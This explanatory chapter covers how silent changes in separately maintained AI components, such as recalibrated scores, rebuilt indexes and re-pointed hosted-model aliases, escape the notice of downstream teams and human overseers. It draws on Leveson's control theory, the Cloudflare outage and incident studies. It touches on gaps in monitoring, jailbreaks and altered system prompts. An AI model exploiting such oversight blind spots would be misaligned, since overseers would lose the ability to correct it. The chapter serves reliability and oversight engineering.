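# Handoff and notification failures between separately maintained AI components and their human overseers

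## What components and overseers must know about each other

Many AI systems used for practical work combine parts that separate teams maintain and change on separate schedules. A company that screens messages or schedules repairs may rent a model from one firm, buy data from another, connect both to its own software, and have staff handle the cases the system cannot settle. A handoff or notification failure occurs when one part changes, or never worked as the other teams believed, and that information does not reach the parts and people that depend on it. The system can then do harm even though an engineer inspecting each part alone would find nothing broken.

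Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a case in which an AI assistant for maintenance work retrieves an outdated repair procedure. The language model presents the procedure as current, and the technician accepts it and takes the wrong action. No step looks like a failure by itself.

This section defines its terms using a hypothetical company that screens the messages its users send each other. The company rents a model from an outside firm. The model gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the message is more likely to be harmful. A router, which is a few lines of the company's own code, sends messages that score above a cut-off to human reviewers. The model and the router are *components*, parts that someone can change without changing the rest. Prompts, data feeds, tools, monitors and test environments are also components.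 A component's *maintainer* is whoever can change it. The outside firm maintains the model, and the company's engineers maintain the router. Because the router uses the model's scores, the model is *upstream* of the router and the router is *downstream* of the model.

The reviewers and their shift lead are *overseers*, people who are responsible for watching the system and can correct or stop it. A *handoff* passes work, warnings or responsibility from one component or person to another, along with the information the recipient needs to continue. One happens when the router puts a message in the overseers' queue. If the outside firm writes to its customers that it has changed the model or is about to, that message is a *change notice*. A change that reaches downstream components or overseers without a notice is a *silent change*.

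Even this small system depends on knowledge that none of its components contains. The router's engineers have to know what a score of 0.8 means. The shift lead has to know roughly how much of the harm ends up in the queue. The outside firm can't warn anybody unless it knows that a customer has based a decision on a score of 0.8.

### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers faced this problem long before people used language models. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a useful account of it in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004). Older methods explained an accident as a chain of events, usually broken parts or human mistakes. Leveson thought this explanation missed a growing class of accidents, including one at a chemical reactor in England.

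A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and of cooling water into the reactor's condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should sound an alarm and leave every control as it stood. When a sensor signalled low oil in a gearbox, the software did both, as instructed. The catalyst had just gone in and the flow of cooling water had only begun to rise, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped through the relief valve into the atmosphere. The system lacked a rule linking the two flows, requiring water to be flowing whenever catalyst entered, so better sensors or more reliable software would not have prevented the accident.

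Leveson therefore treats safety as a matter of control. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, she holds that a controller needs a goal, a means of acting on the system, a model of the system, and a way to find out what state the system is in. Her example in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) is a thermostat, which has a set temperature, a switch for the heating, a stored value for the room temperature, and a sensor that updates that value. The controller's model of the system is called its *process model*. A person's process model consists of beliefs about how the system works and what it is doing now, while a program's may be a few variables. The invented router's process model is the constant 0.8 and an unwritten assumption about the scale the scoring model uses.

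A controller acts on its process model, which is its only access to the system. If the model is wrong, the controller may issue an unsafe command, issue a sound one at the wrong time, stop too early or too late, or fail to act when action is needed. A person who supervises automation needs a model of the process and a model of how the automation behaves, so the shift lead must understand both the messages and the router.

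Change notices, like feedback, help keep the process model current. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), a set of teaching slides on the hazard analysis method that grew out of Leveson's theory, describes the process model as formed from feedback "and other information". A change notice belongs to that other information. Feedback can reveal a change only after the change has affected something that somebody measures, whereas a notice can arrive beforehand.

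### How the picture and the system come apart

A process model can be wrong from the start because of bad training or a mistaken requirement. When parts are maintained separately, the model more often starts out right and becomes wrong later, when one part of the system changes and the parts that should change with it do not. Leveson calls this *asynchronous evolution*, a term from the French researcher Jacques Leplat.

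Sometimes nobody sends notice of a change. In 1998 ground controllers lost contact with SOHO, a spacecraft that observes the Sun. According to Leveson, one factor was that no one had told the operators about a functional change in a procedure for spinning down the gyroscopes, so their understanding of it was outdated.

A message can also be sent but never received. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. The fighters had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions older radios could not receive. Their pilots had a list of aircraft types that required switching to the ordinary mode, but *Engineering a Safer World* recounts that the list omitted the Black Hawks, which still had the old radios. The helicopter crews therefore could not hear the fighters' broadcasts. Similarly, a change notice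 would not reach a downstream team missing from its mailing list.

The damage from missing or misleading feedback is harder to notice. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators commanded a valve to move, and the panel indicated that it had moved when it had not. The designers had wired the indicator to show only that power had reached the valve. Delayed feedback can be as bad as missing feedback, because the system may have changed between the sensor's reading and the controller's action.

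Finally, two controllers can hold beliefs that are each plausible but contradict each other. On the day of the shootdown, the officer responsible for aircraft surveillance believed she only had to track aircraft south of the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area north of that line believed the officer was tracking aircraft there too. A Milstar satellite went astray for a related reason. No check caught a typing error on the tape that loaded data into its launch vehicle, because each group involved in testing assumed another group had run the software with the real tape.

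Leplat found such gaps at an iron and steel works too. A signal that told the transport workers about the state of the blast furnace broke down and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments each waited for the other to repair it. In a steel-industry study that Leveson cites, 67 per cent of technical incidents with material damage occurred in areas where two parties worked on the same thing, although these areas made up a small part of the total. Faverge linked such problems to the number of management levels between the workers and their nearest common manager. If he was right, an AI system assembled from several companies' products is at greater risk of them, because its maintainers may have no common manager.

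Accidents usually combine several of these gaps. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, exploded during a restart. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, traces part of the cause to the catalyst. Tests had once shown that it did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid that operators used to warm the reactor, but its composition changed over the years and nobody tested it again. Similar incidents, without explosions, had occurred at other Shell installations, yet designers and operators at Moerdijk still believed that a runaway reaction was impossible. The operators also had no display of how fast the temperature was rising. They took the pressure swings and alarms for normal and added heat. An automatic system meant to keep liquid out of the flare then closed the gas outlet, as designed, which trapped the gas.

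This theory's breadth is a reason for caution, because an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find some belief that did not match the facts. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist between her method and its main rival in the process industry, HAZOP, in which a team works through a plant and asks what would happen if a flow or pressure deviated from its intended value. The comparison she rates highest concerns one fertilizer plant. A qualified HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed that a seal-gas valve had to close when another unit tripped, a gap that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. This is good evidence that competent people overlook interactions, but a single plant is little evidence of how often they do so elsewhere.

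Work applying Leveson's scheme to AI is more recent and more limited. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to a human who controls a system containing an AI model. They list updates to the AI model, learning during use and shifts in the system's input data among the things that can make the human's process model inaccurate. They derived the list by reasoning through the parts of a control loop and tried it on one hypothetical application, an intelligence agency's chat monitor. They left out automated controllers and systems with several AI agents. Their work makes it plausible that Leveson's categories apply to AI, but it doesn't establish which of them matter most in practice.

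### An invented example: the recalibrated score

The invented company's model scores 10,000 messages a day, of which 400 are harmful. The router sends the 500 messages that score above 0.8 to the reviewers, and 360 of those are harmful. The other 40 harmful messages get through.

The model's maintainers notice that its scores are too high. If the scores were accurate probabilities, more than 80 per cent of the messages scoring above 0.8 would be harmful, but only 360 out of 500, or 72 per cent, are. Without telling anyone, the maintainers recalibrate the scores with a function that lowers these inflated values and keeps all messages in the same order.

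| Per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored above 0.8 | 500 | 100 |
| Harmful messages among them | 360 (72%) | 95 (95%) |
| Harmful messages missed | 40 | 305 |
| Share of harmful messages caught | 90% | 24% |

The new version is at least as good as the old one on the maintainers' own tests. Pan and colleagues distinguish a score's *discrimination*, which is how well it sorts harmful cases from harmless ones, from its *calibration*, which is how well the stated confidence agrees with what then happens. They advise measuring both wherever a threshold decides whether a system acts or calls for a human. Here discrimination is unchanged, because common measures of it depend only on the order of the cases, and calibration has improved. The change was a textbook repair, and Pan and colleagues' table of AI failures lists calibration as one of the remedies for overconfidence. It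 would have passed both recommended measurements, but it broke the match between a scale in one component and a constant in another, which neither measurement covers.

The router works too. It compares each score with 0.8 and sends on whatever exceeds it.

The reviewers' queue has shrunk by four fifths and nearly everything in it deserves their attention, so to them the system seems to have improved. A shift lead who remembered that some 400 harmful messages arrive each day might wonder why only 95 now reached the queue, but a quiet week would explain the drop equally well. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that applies here: "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The reviewers see only the messages sent to them, so they can notice false alarms but not misses. Had they also opened 200 randomly chosen messages not sent to them each day, they would have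 found about one harmful message per sample before the change and about six after it.

The router's engineers could easily have restored the old result if someone had told them that the scale had changed. The order of the messages was the same, so they only had to lower the cut-off to the new score of the message ranked 500th.

In practice, retraining usually also reorders the cases, because learned components are entangled, so a change in one input or part alters how the others behave. Even an overseer who reads a notice that calibration has improved may be unable to tell what the system will now do differently, a difficulty known as update opacity.

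### Faults, attacks and changes in the outside world

The 305 missed messages could have other causes, which would need different remedies. One way to tell the causes apart is to ask who knew about the change when it happened and whether that person had a reason to keep quiet.

If a bug made the model return 0.1 for every message above a certain length, that would be a component fault. The model would violate its own specification, a test of the model alone could expose the bug, and its maintainers could fix it without learning anything about routers. The recalibrated model, by contrast, passes every test of the model alone.

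In an attack, unlike an accident, somebody knows about the failure and hides it. A fraudster might tamper with the scores or word messages so that they score low. The difference hardly matters for some purposes. Leveson notes that her method of hazard analysis treats intentional and unintentional causes alike, and a random check of unsent messages would turn up harmful ones in either case. It matters a good deal for notices, because a rule that maintainers must announce their changes does nothing to stop an attacker.

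Users may also take up new slang that the model has never seen. No maintainer has altered anything in that case, so nobody could have sent a notice, and the problem can be found only by measurement.

In a handoff failure, a maintainer made or knew of the change, did not want to conceal it, and could have prevented the harm by telling the right people. Existing classifications tend not to separate these failures from others. Pan and colleagues group new users, new sensors, new policies and new document collections as causes of drift, and they list a changed tool interface beside timeouts as a tool failure. The grouping is reasonable from downstream, where the symptoms look much the same, but it combines changes that somebody decides to make, such as replacing a document collection or altering an interface, with events such as new users arriving on their own.

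What counts as the environment depends on the component. The Ariane 5 rocket flew a different path from its predecessor, Ariane 4, but carried inertial reference software that its engineers had not adapted to the new path. The rocket was lost shortly after launch in 1996. The loss counts as a handoff failure because the flight path, though part of the software's environment, was a project design decision that the people who made it could have checked against the software's assumptions.

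## How a change in one component breaks another

Engineers have much less to check a design decision against in a learned component than they had in Ariane's software. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Programmers divide ordinary software into modules with stated behaviour, so that a team can rewrite the inside of one module without disturbing the others. People use machine learning precisely when they can't state the behaviour they want without relying on data. The boundary between two learned components therefore depends on the data that shaped them, and a change to one component often alters how the other behaves.

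These researchers all worked at Google and argued from their experience there, without giving counts of failures. Later experiments have measured some of the mechanisms they named.

### Entanglement and undeclared consumers

A model that combines several inputs learns a weight for each that depends on the others. If the values of one input shift, retraining may change all the weights, and adding or removing an input can have the same effect. Sculley and colleagues call this *entanglement* and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In one of their examples, a company adopts new product numbers and gives its model both the old and new numbers to ease the transition. The model continues to depend on the old numbers for some older products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, which removes an input the model still uses.

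An *undeclared consumer* is a component that uses another component's output without the other's maintainers knowing. Suppose the invented screening company logs its model's scores, and the customer-support team runs a small program that reads the log and suspends users whose messages average above 0.6. Neither the outside firm nor the router's engineers know about the program. When the firm recalibrates the model, some suspensions stop, and warning the router's engineers would not have prevented this.

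Sculley and colleagues at Google found that when other systems use a component's output without its maintainers' knowledge, they are hard to detect unless access to that output is restricted. Under deadline pressure, people use the most convenient signal. Compilers and linkers can list dependencies between pieces of code, but comparable tools for data were far less common at the time.

### Corrections that outlive the error

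When a team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one, the quick way is to train a second model that takes the first one's output and learns a small correction. Another team may later add a model that corrects the second one's output. Sculley and colleagues call the result a *correction cascade*. Each correction depends on the errors of the model below it.

In an invented example, an upstream component of a car's cruise control underestimates the speed of the vehicle ahead by 5 km/h. The downstream team noticed this long ago and adds 5 km/h to the estimate. When the vehicle ahead is travelling at 60 km/h, the upstream component estimates 55 and the downstream correction brings the figure back to 60.

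| Upstream estimate | Downstream correction | Speed the controller uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | +5 | 60 | 0 |
| 60 (repaired) | +5 | 65 | 5 too high |
| 55 | none (removed) | 55 | 5 too low |
| 60 (repaired) | none (removed) | 60 | 0 |

The repair corrects the upstream reading, but the downstream component still adds its 5 km/h correction, so the system's speed is now 5 km/h too high. At that error, a controller that worked out the gap from speed alone would overestimate it by about 14 metres after ten seconds. If a partial repair left the upstream reading 2 km/h low, the controller would still use a speed 3 km/h too high. The downstream team cannot safely remove its correction first either. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", since a change by either team alone makes the whole system worse. The teams have to make their changes together, which requires each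 to know what the other has done.

A team can train the original model to handle both problems, or accept the extra work of a separate model for the second one. When another team controls an input, the team using it can freeze a copy and rely on that until someone has vetted the new version. But the frozen copy grows stale, and somebody has to maintain several versions of the same input.

Developers who build on language models write similar corrections into prompts and ordinary code. An agent's *harness* is the software around the model that runs its work loop, supplies its tools and manages its context. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and those assumptions become outdated as models improve. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached the limit on how much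 text it could process at once, so Anthropic added context resets to its harness. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't finish early, so the resets no longer served a purpose.

That correction was useless but not harmful, and Anthropic maintained both the model and the harness. Its customers maintain their own harnesses, and for them Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models" as a topic in its guidance on Claude Fable 5.2.

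In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) introduced a way to measure the effect of a repair before building it. They studied an image-captioning system with three components. A visual detector lists words for what it finds in the image, a language model composes likely captions from those words without access to the image, and a third component picks the best caption. They paid crowd workers to correct the detector's lists for 1,000 images, ran the other components unchanged, and had workers rate the resulting captions.

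Correcting the objects in the lists raised the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 69.1 per cent. Correcting the activities instead lowered it to 57.1 per cent, a drop of seven images in a thousand that could be chance. Correcting both gave 68.0 per cent, slightly less than correcting the objects alone. The mechanism is clearer in individual images. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and produced a caption about a person. When a new model version causes such a loss in a case that used to work, engineers call it a negative flip.

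### When retraining does not help

Retraining would solve the cruise-control problem. The estimate no longer reads low, so a correction learned from fresh data would add nothing. But *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that a better upstream model can do lasting harm even when everybody downstream retrains.

In their definition, a model *v* feeds a model *w*, and each has its own fixed test. The upstream team replaces *v* with *v′*, which does better on *v*'s test. The downstream team then retrains *w* on the output of *v′*, using the same learning method, to get *w′*. If *w′* does worse on its test than *w* did, the change was a *self-defeating improvement*.

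To explain how this can happen, they split the downstream model's error into parts. Take four levels of loss on the downstream task, where lower is better:

- L₀, the lowest loss that any model could reach from the original data
- L₁, the lowest that any model could reach from the upstream model's output
- L₂, the lowest that a model of the type the downstream team uses could reach from that output
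- L₃, the loss of the model that the team actually trained

The avoidable loss is then

L₃ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂).

The first bracket, the *upstream error*, grows when the new upstream model discards information the downstream task needs. For example, a model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to represent all dogs alike, which makes its output useless for telling breeds apart. The second, the *downstream approximation error*, grows when the new output is more accurate but requires a rule the downstream model can't express, such as a curved boundary when the model can draw only straight lines. The third, the *downstream estimation error*, grows when the downstream model can express a suitable rule but the team has too few training examples to find it. A self-defeating improvement must increase at least one of these errors.

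A system with two upstream models can also get worse through what Wu and colleagues call *upstream compatibility error*. Suppose the screening company uses two models, and neither ever flags a harmless message. Out of 100 harmful messages, the first model catches 80. The second catches 60, including the 20 that the first one misses. A router that acts when either model flags a message catches all 100. The second model's maintainers then release a version that catches the same 80 as the first model. Their model now catches a third more harmful messages, but the system catches 80 instead of 100. Retraining the router can't recover the other 20, because both models now give those messages the same output as harmless ones. Sculley and colleagues had warned of this problem in systems that combine several models' answers.

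Wu and colleagues also tested a system like those in self-driving cars. Two side-by-side cameras photograph a street, and a model estimates each point's *disparity*, the distance it shifts between the two images. The system converts disparity into depth and passes the result to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. The team trained a baseline version of the disparity model to minimise errors in depth, and another version to minimise errors in disparity itself. The second version did better on the upstream test, with an average disparity error of 1.21 compared with the baseline's 1.28.

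The researchers then retrained the detectors on each version. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and makes fewer false detections.

| Detector | With the baseline | With the improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
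| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN trained on near ones only | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet trained on near ones only | 44.10 | 46.14 |

The geometry explains the car result, because depth equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, a disparity of 40 means 10 metres and a disparity of 39 means 10.3 metres, so an error of one unit changes the depth by about 25 centimetres. At 50 metres, where the disparity is only 8, reading it as 7 changes the depth by about 7 metres. The new version was more accurate than the old one within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most cars are.

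The pedestrian detector did worse even though it was tested only on people within 20 metres, where the new version was better. It had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier, and Wu and colleagues think this noise made it harder for the detector to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When they left distant pedestrians out of the training data, the new version helped both detectors.

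The experiment covers one dataset and one pair of disparity models, and it does not report how much results vary between training runs, so the one-point losses on cars could partly be noise. The "improvement" also depended on scoring disparity rather than depth, though upstream teams do choose their own scores. In the pedestrian case, a notice that the average error had fallen from 1.28 to 1.21 would have prompted the detector's maintainers to retrain, but to retrain successfully they also needed to know that the model had become more accurate for nearby objects and less accurate for distant ones.

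Recent studies of language-model systems have reached similar conclusions. Many of these systems use *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a retriever searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) tested three changes that each improved the search on its own. The separate gains added up to 46.6 per cent, but a pipeline that combined the three changes improved by only 17.2 per cent. Across 17 combinations, the improvement fell short of the sum of the separate gains by 7 to 72 per cent, with a median of 41 per cent.

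Combining components can also make a system worse, rather than just improve it less than expected. In a test described in *RAGExplorer* (2026), an expert expected larger search and ranking models to beat smaller ones, but the system answered 55 per cent of questions correctly with the larger pair and 59 per cent with the smaller pair. The larger search model had fetched more passages that resembled the question without helping to answer it. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also reports cases where deeper searches found the right passage more often but the answers got worse.

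### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

In the Cloudflare outage, a change to database permissions took down websites around the world. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. The company carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Every request passes through its proxies, the programs that apply each customer's settings. One proxy module runs a machine-learning model that scores how likely a request is to come from a bot, and customers use the scores to decide which bots to block.

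The bot model reads a file that lists its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make a prediction. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare promptly sent each new version to its whole network because attackers change their methods quickly.

At 11:05 UTC engineers changed the database's access rules. Users already had implicit access to a second set of underlying tables, and the change made that access explicit so that the database could apply limits and permissions more precisely. As a side effect, a request for a table's columns now also returned the columns of the underlying tables. The query that built the feature file selected columns by table name without specifying the database, so it began to return duplicates.

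The bot module reserved memory for at most 200 features, while the model used about 60. The oversized file exceeded that limit. Cloudflare's numbers aren't quite consistent. The list must have more than tripled to pass 200, but Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled and the rows as having "more than" doubled.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the two failed differently. In the new proxy, the code that loaded the file did not handle errors, so the program crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Customers on the old proxy who had rules to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, and saw no error that explained why.

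The first errors reached customer traffic at 11:28, according to Cloudflare's timeline, and an automatic test detected the problem at 11:31. Finding the cause took about two more hours. The database change was reaching the cluster gradually, and the query ran every five minutes. It produced a bad file when it ran on an updated part of the cluster and a good one when it ran elsewhere. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, also went down, by coincidence. Engineers suspected an attack and discussed whether it was part of a recent series of very large attacks.

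The engineers first investigated a storage service that was returning errors. At 13:05 they routed that service and the company's login product around the failing proxy, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. At 14:24 they stopped producing new files and then restored an older working one, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30. The last services recovered at 17:06.

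| Part | What had to hold for it to work | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Query that built the file | The database lists each column once | It also listed the underlying tables' columns |
| Distribution of the file | Files made inside the company are sound | The bad file went to the whole network |
| Bot module | The file has at most 200 features | It had more |
| New proxy's loading code | Loading the file never fails | It failed, and the proxy crashed |
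| Customers' blocking rules, on the old proxy | A score reflects the request | Every request scored zero |

Each of these conditions had held until that morning. Cloudflare acknowledges that people had made assumptions about what such a query would return. In its account, Cloudflare doesn't mention the database engineers notifying the bot team, or say whether the engineers knew the query existed. If they didn't, the query was an undeclared consumer of the database's list of columns.

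ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company that recorded the errors from outside, read Cloudflare's review as finding a "component-level failure" in the bot service. This is partly right, because a tester who knew nothing about databases could have exposed the crash by giving the new proxy an oversized file. Cloudflare has promised, among other remedies, to check its own files as strictly as it checks its customers' input. A stricter proxy would have kept the sites online, but the query would still have produced a wrong list every five minutes.

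### What 150 incidents show

Cloudflare's tests caught the problem within three minutes because web pages stopped loading. A change that only makes answers worse can take much longer to discover. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 150 incidents in systems with at least two interacting AI components. In 51 per cent of the incidents, the system kept passing its health checks while its output was wrong. These failures took an average of 4.2 days to detect, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

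Their leading example is a retrieval system whose F1 score fell from 0.82 to 0.59 and stayed there for 11 days before anyone noticed. F1 combines *precision*, the share of what a system returns that is correct, and *recall*, the share of what it should have returned that it did return. It is twice their product divided by their sum. If six words of a ten-word answer appear in an eight-word reference answer, precision is 0.6, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.67.

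The retriever in this system represents each document and question as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and returns a fixed number of documents whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. According to Paul and Nandy, a rebuild of the document index changed how the system normalised its embeddings, which shifted the similarities, and 40 per cent of the returned documents were now irrelevant. The retriever still returned the usual number of documents, and the language model still wrote fluent answers from them. The health checks covered response time, error rate and uptime, all of which were normal. Paul and Nandy don't name the system, so outsiders can't check their account.

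In a similar case from the anonymised incidents, a scheduled job rebuilt an index with a new embedding model, while the component that encoded users' questions kept the old one. Average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the system answered from irrelevant documents for nine days until a user complained.

In a controlled experiment reported in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) replaced an embedding model with a newer version whose embeddings were the same length, so an index could hold both old and new embeddings without raising an error. Rebuilding the whole index improved accuracy by 11.90 percentage points, while an index with half old and half new embeddings improved by only 4.96 points. A team that compared accuracy before and after the upgrade would have seen an improvement and might not have noticed that the migration was incomplete.

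Paul and Nandy took 97 of their incidents from public reports and the issue trackers of 12 open-source projects. The other 53 are anonymised company reports from a small number of organisations. Two researchers sorted the incidents into 23 failure modes in five groups: retrieval (38 incidents); text generation (31); tools (29); orchestration, meaning the coordination of the other parts (28); and integration, where data crosses from one component to another (24). The most common mode, at 10.7 per cent of incidents, was an index that no longer matched the model or the data. Changes to a tool's interface that broke the components using it made up 5.3 per cent.

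Some failures spread through shared resources instead of data. In eight of ten incidents involving timeouts, one slow tool cut the whole system's throughput by 60 to 80 per cent within minutes, because the orchestrator held memory while it waited.

These percentages describe the collected incidents and don't measure how often AI systems fail. The public cases lean towards two popular toolkits, LangChain and LlamaIndex. The collection also includes only incidents with a documented cause, so it misses silent failures that nobody found or explained. The true share of silent failures may therefore be higher than 51 per cent, and the true delay may be longer than 4.2 days. Other operators report the same blind spot in monitoring. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026), based on a year of running such systems for a large organisation, concludes that each model's response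 time, throughput and error rate failed to reveal problems in the system as a whole, although its example concerns delays rather than wrong answers.

Paul and Nandy also claim large benefits for several defences. A *typed interface* specifies what kind of data may cross a boundary, such as a number or a date in a named field, and software checks every message against that specification. They found that typed interfaces eliminated 92 per cent of integration failures. A *semantic validator* checks meaning, such as whether a tool's result lies in a plausible range or whether an answer addresses the question. They report that validators caught 81 per cent of errors with the right form but the wrong content.

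Both figures come from a test system the researchers built with six components: a router, a retriever, a reranker, a language model, a tool runner and an orchestrator. They designed and introduced 23 faults, one for each failure mode. One fault silently swapped the embedding model, and another slowed responses by 200 milliseconds at a time. They ran each scenario 100 times with and without each defence. The margins of error, 3 points for typed interfaces and 7 for validators, reflect variation within this one system. Paul and Nandy caution that the figures are indicative and that they ran no tests in production.

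Unlike the paper, the Paul and Nandy workshop slides could give the impression that real deployments were compared, because they describe comparisons across "matched incident cohorts". The slides also give 40 per cent as the most that any single defence cut recovery time, whereas in the paper it is the largest share of failure modes that any single defence addresses. Both report that three or more defences together cut recovery time by 71 per cent, from 28.7 to 8.4 minutes in the paper. That comparison was with basic monitoring that lacked even the automatic retries many teams already use.

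There are further reasons to discount the results. The same researchers wrote the list of faults and chose the defences, so the defences faced the problems they were meant for. The paper doesn't report how often the defences raised false alarms, and a validator that rejected everything would catch every error. The paper also credits typed interfaces with preventing an incident that can't have happened as described. A confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and then failed an equality test. Both languages normally store such numbers in a 64-bit format in which these two are identical.

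A check on data types would also have missed the invented company's recalibration, since the new scores were still numbers between 0 and 1. It would have missed the mismatched index too, since the embeddings were still lists of numbers. For retrieval, Paul and Nandy tested a different check, which raises an alarm when the average similarity of the retrieved documents is below 0.62. It would have caught the nine-day incident, where the average had fallen to 0.41. But somebody has to choose the threshold for a particular embedding model, and it would be wrong for a later model with a different typical similarity.

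## Hosted models that change under the same name

A team that uses a hosted model may not know when its thresholds need checking, as it would if it had replaced its own embedding model. The team's program sends each request to a model name, such as "deepseek-chat", and the provider decides which model and settings that name refers to. If the provider changes them, the team's code stays the same and no error appears.

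### What stands behind a name

The most obvious change a provider can make to a hosted model is to its *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. A provider may retrain a model to improve its manner or to block a new *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around its safety training. But *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists many parts of a hosted system that a provider can alter without changing the weights, including prompts, safety filters, search tools and the amount of computing spent on each answer.

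The *system prompt* is a set of standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. In 2025, altered system prompts reached users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X three times. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI attributed two of the incidents to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

*Routing* sends a request to one of several models or groups of servers. *Default settings* apply when a request doesn't specify something, such as how long the model should reason before it answers. Providers also choose the *numerical precision*, the number of bits used to store and process each of a model's numbers. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can reduce its quality. The *serving software* runs the model and includes the compiler that turns its calculations into instructions for a particular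 chip.

A hosted model's answers vary slightly even when nobody changes anything. A server processes several customers' requests in one batch, and the mix of requests affects the results of the arithmetic. Identical requests may also run on different chips. This constant variation makes it harder for customers to notice a real change.

### Aliases and snapshots

An *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a new version. DeepSeek, for example, pointed its alias deepseek-chat at ten documented releases in nineteen months. A *snapshot* is one fixed version with its own identifier, often containing a date, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. Customers can't always tell the two apart by name. Anthropic, for example, has given snapshots names without a date since its Claude 4.6 models.

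Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on what they disclose. All nine offer dated or numbered identifiers, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, meaning keep using until they choose to move. Only two publish which snapshot each alias currently points to. One person scored the providers from public documents and a co-author audited the evidence, so a low score means that they found no public statement, and the provider may still have the facility.

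A snapshot is meant to fix the weights, but it doesn't necessarily fix the filters, precision, routing or serving software. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies a content filter by default to GPT-5 models that OpenAI's own service offers without it. Together AI says it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision at which it runs the same weights. A customer can reduce the randomness of the answers or supply a fixed random seed, but the provider can still change the system.

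Outsiders usually can't check the weights either, because the model name in each reply is just text added by the provider's software. The hosting company Replicate comes closest to offering a check, because it identifies each deployment by a *hash*, a code computed from the deployment's contents. A customer who noted the hash can later confirm that the model is the same.

The gap also affects people who rely on published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but doesn't identify which dated snapshots were tested. An overseer reading it can't tell whether it describes the model their own company is calling.

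Pinning a snapshot might not have protected the invented screening company from the recalibrated scores. If the outside firm had recalibrated by retraining the model, the old snapshot would have kept the old scale. But the firm applied a function to the finished scores, which it could have done in its serving software for every snapshot at once.

### Better on average, worse on some cases

Suppose the outside firm now releases a more accurate version. The company tests both versions on 1,000 messages whose correct labels it knows.

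| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 90 to 92 per cent. The new version repairs 50 cases, or 5 per cent, and breaks 30, or 3 per cent. The 30 are *negative flips*, and Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, defined the *negative flip rate* as their share of all cases:

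negative flip rate = (cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases) = 30 / 1,000 = 3%.

The change in accuracy is the share repaired minus the share broken, here 5 − 3 = 2 points. Accuracy figures show only this difference, which could also come from repairing 2 per cent and breaking nothing, or from repairing 10 per cent and breaking 8. Of the new version's 80 errors, 30 are in places where the company had no reason to expect any and may have no reviewer or rule to catch them.

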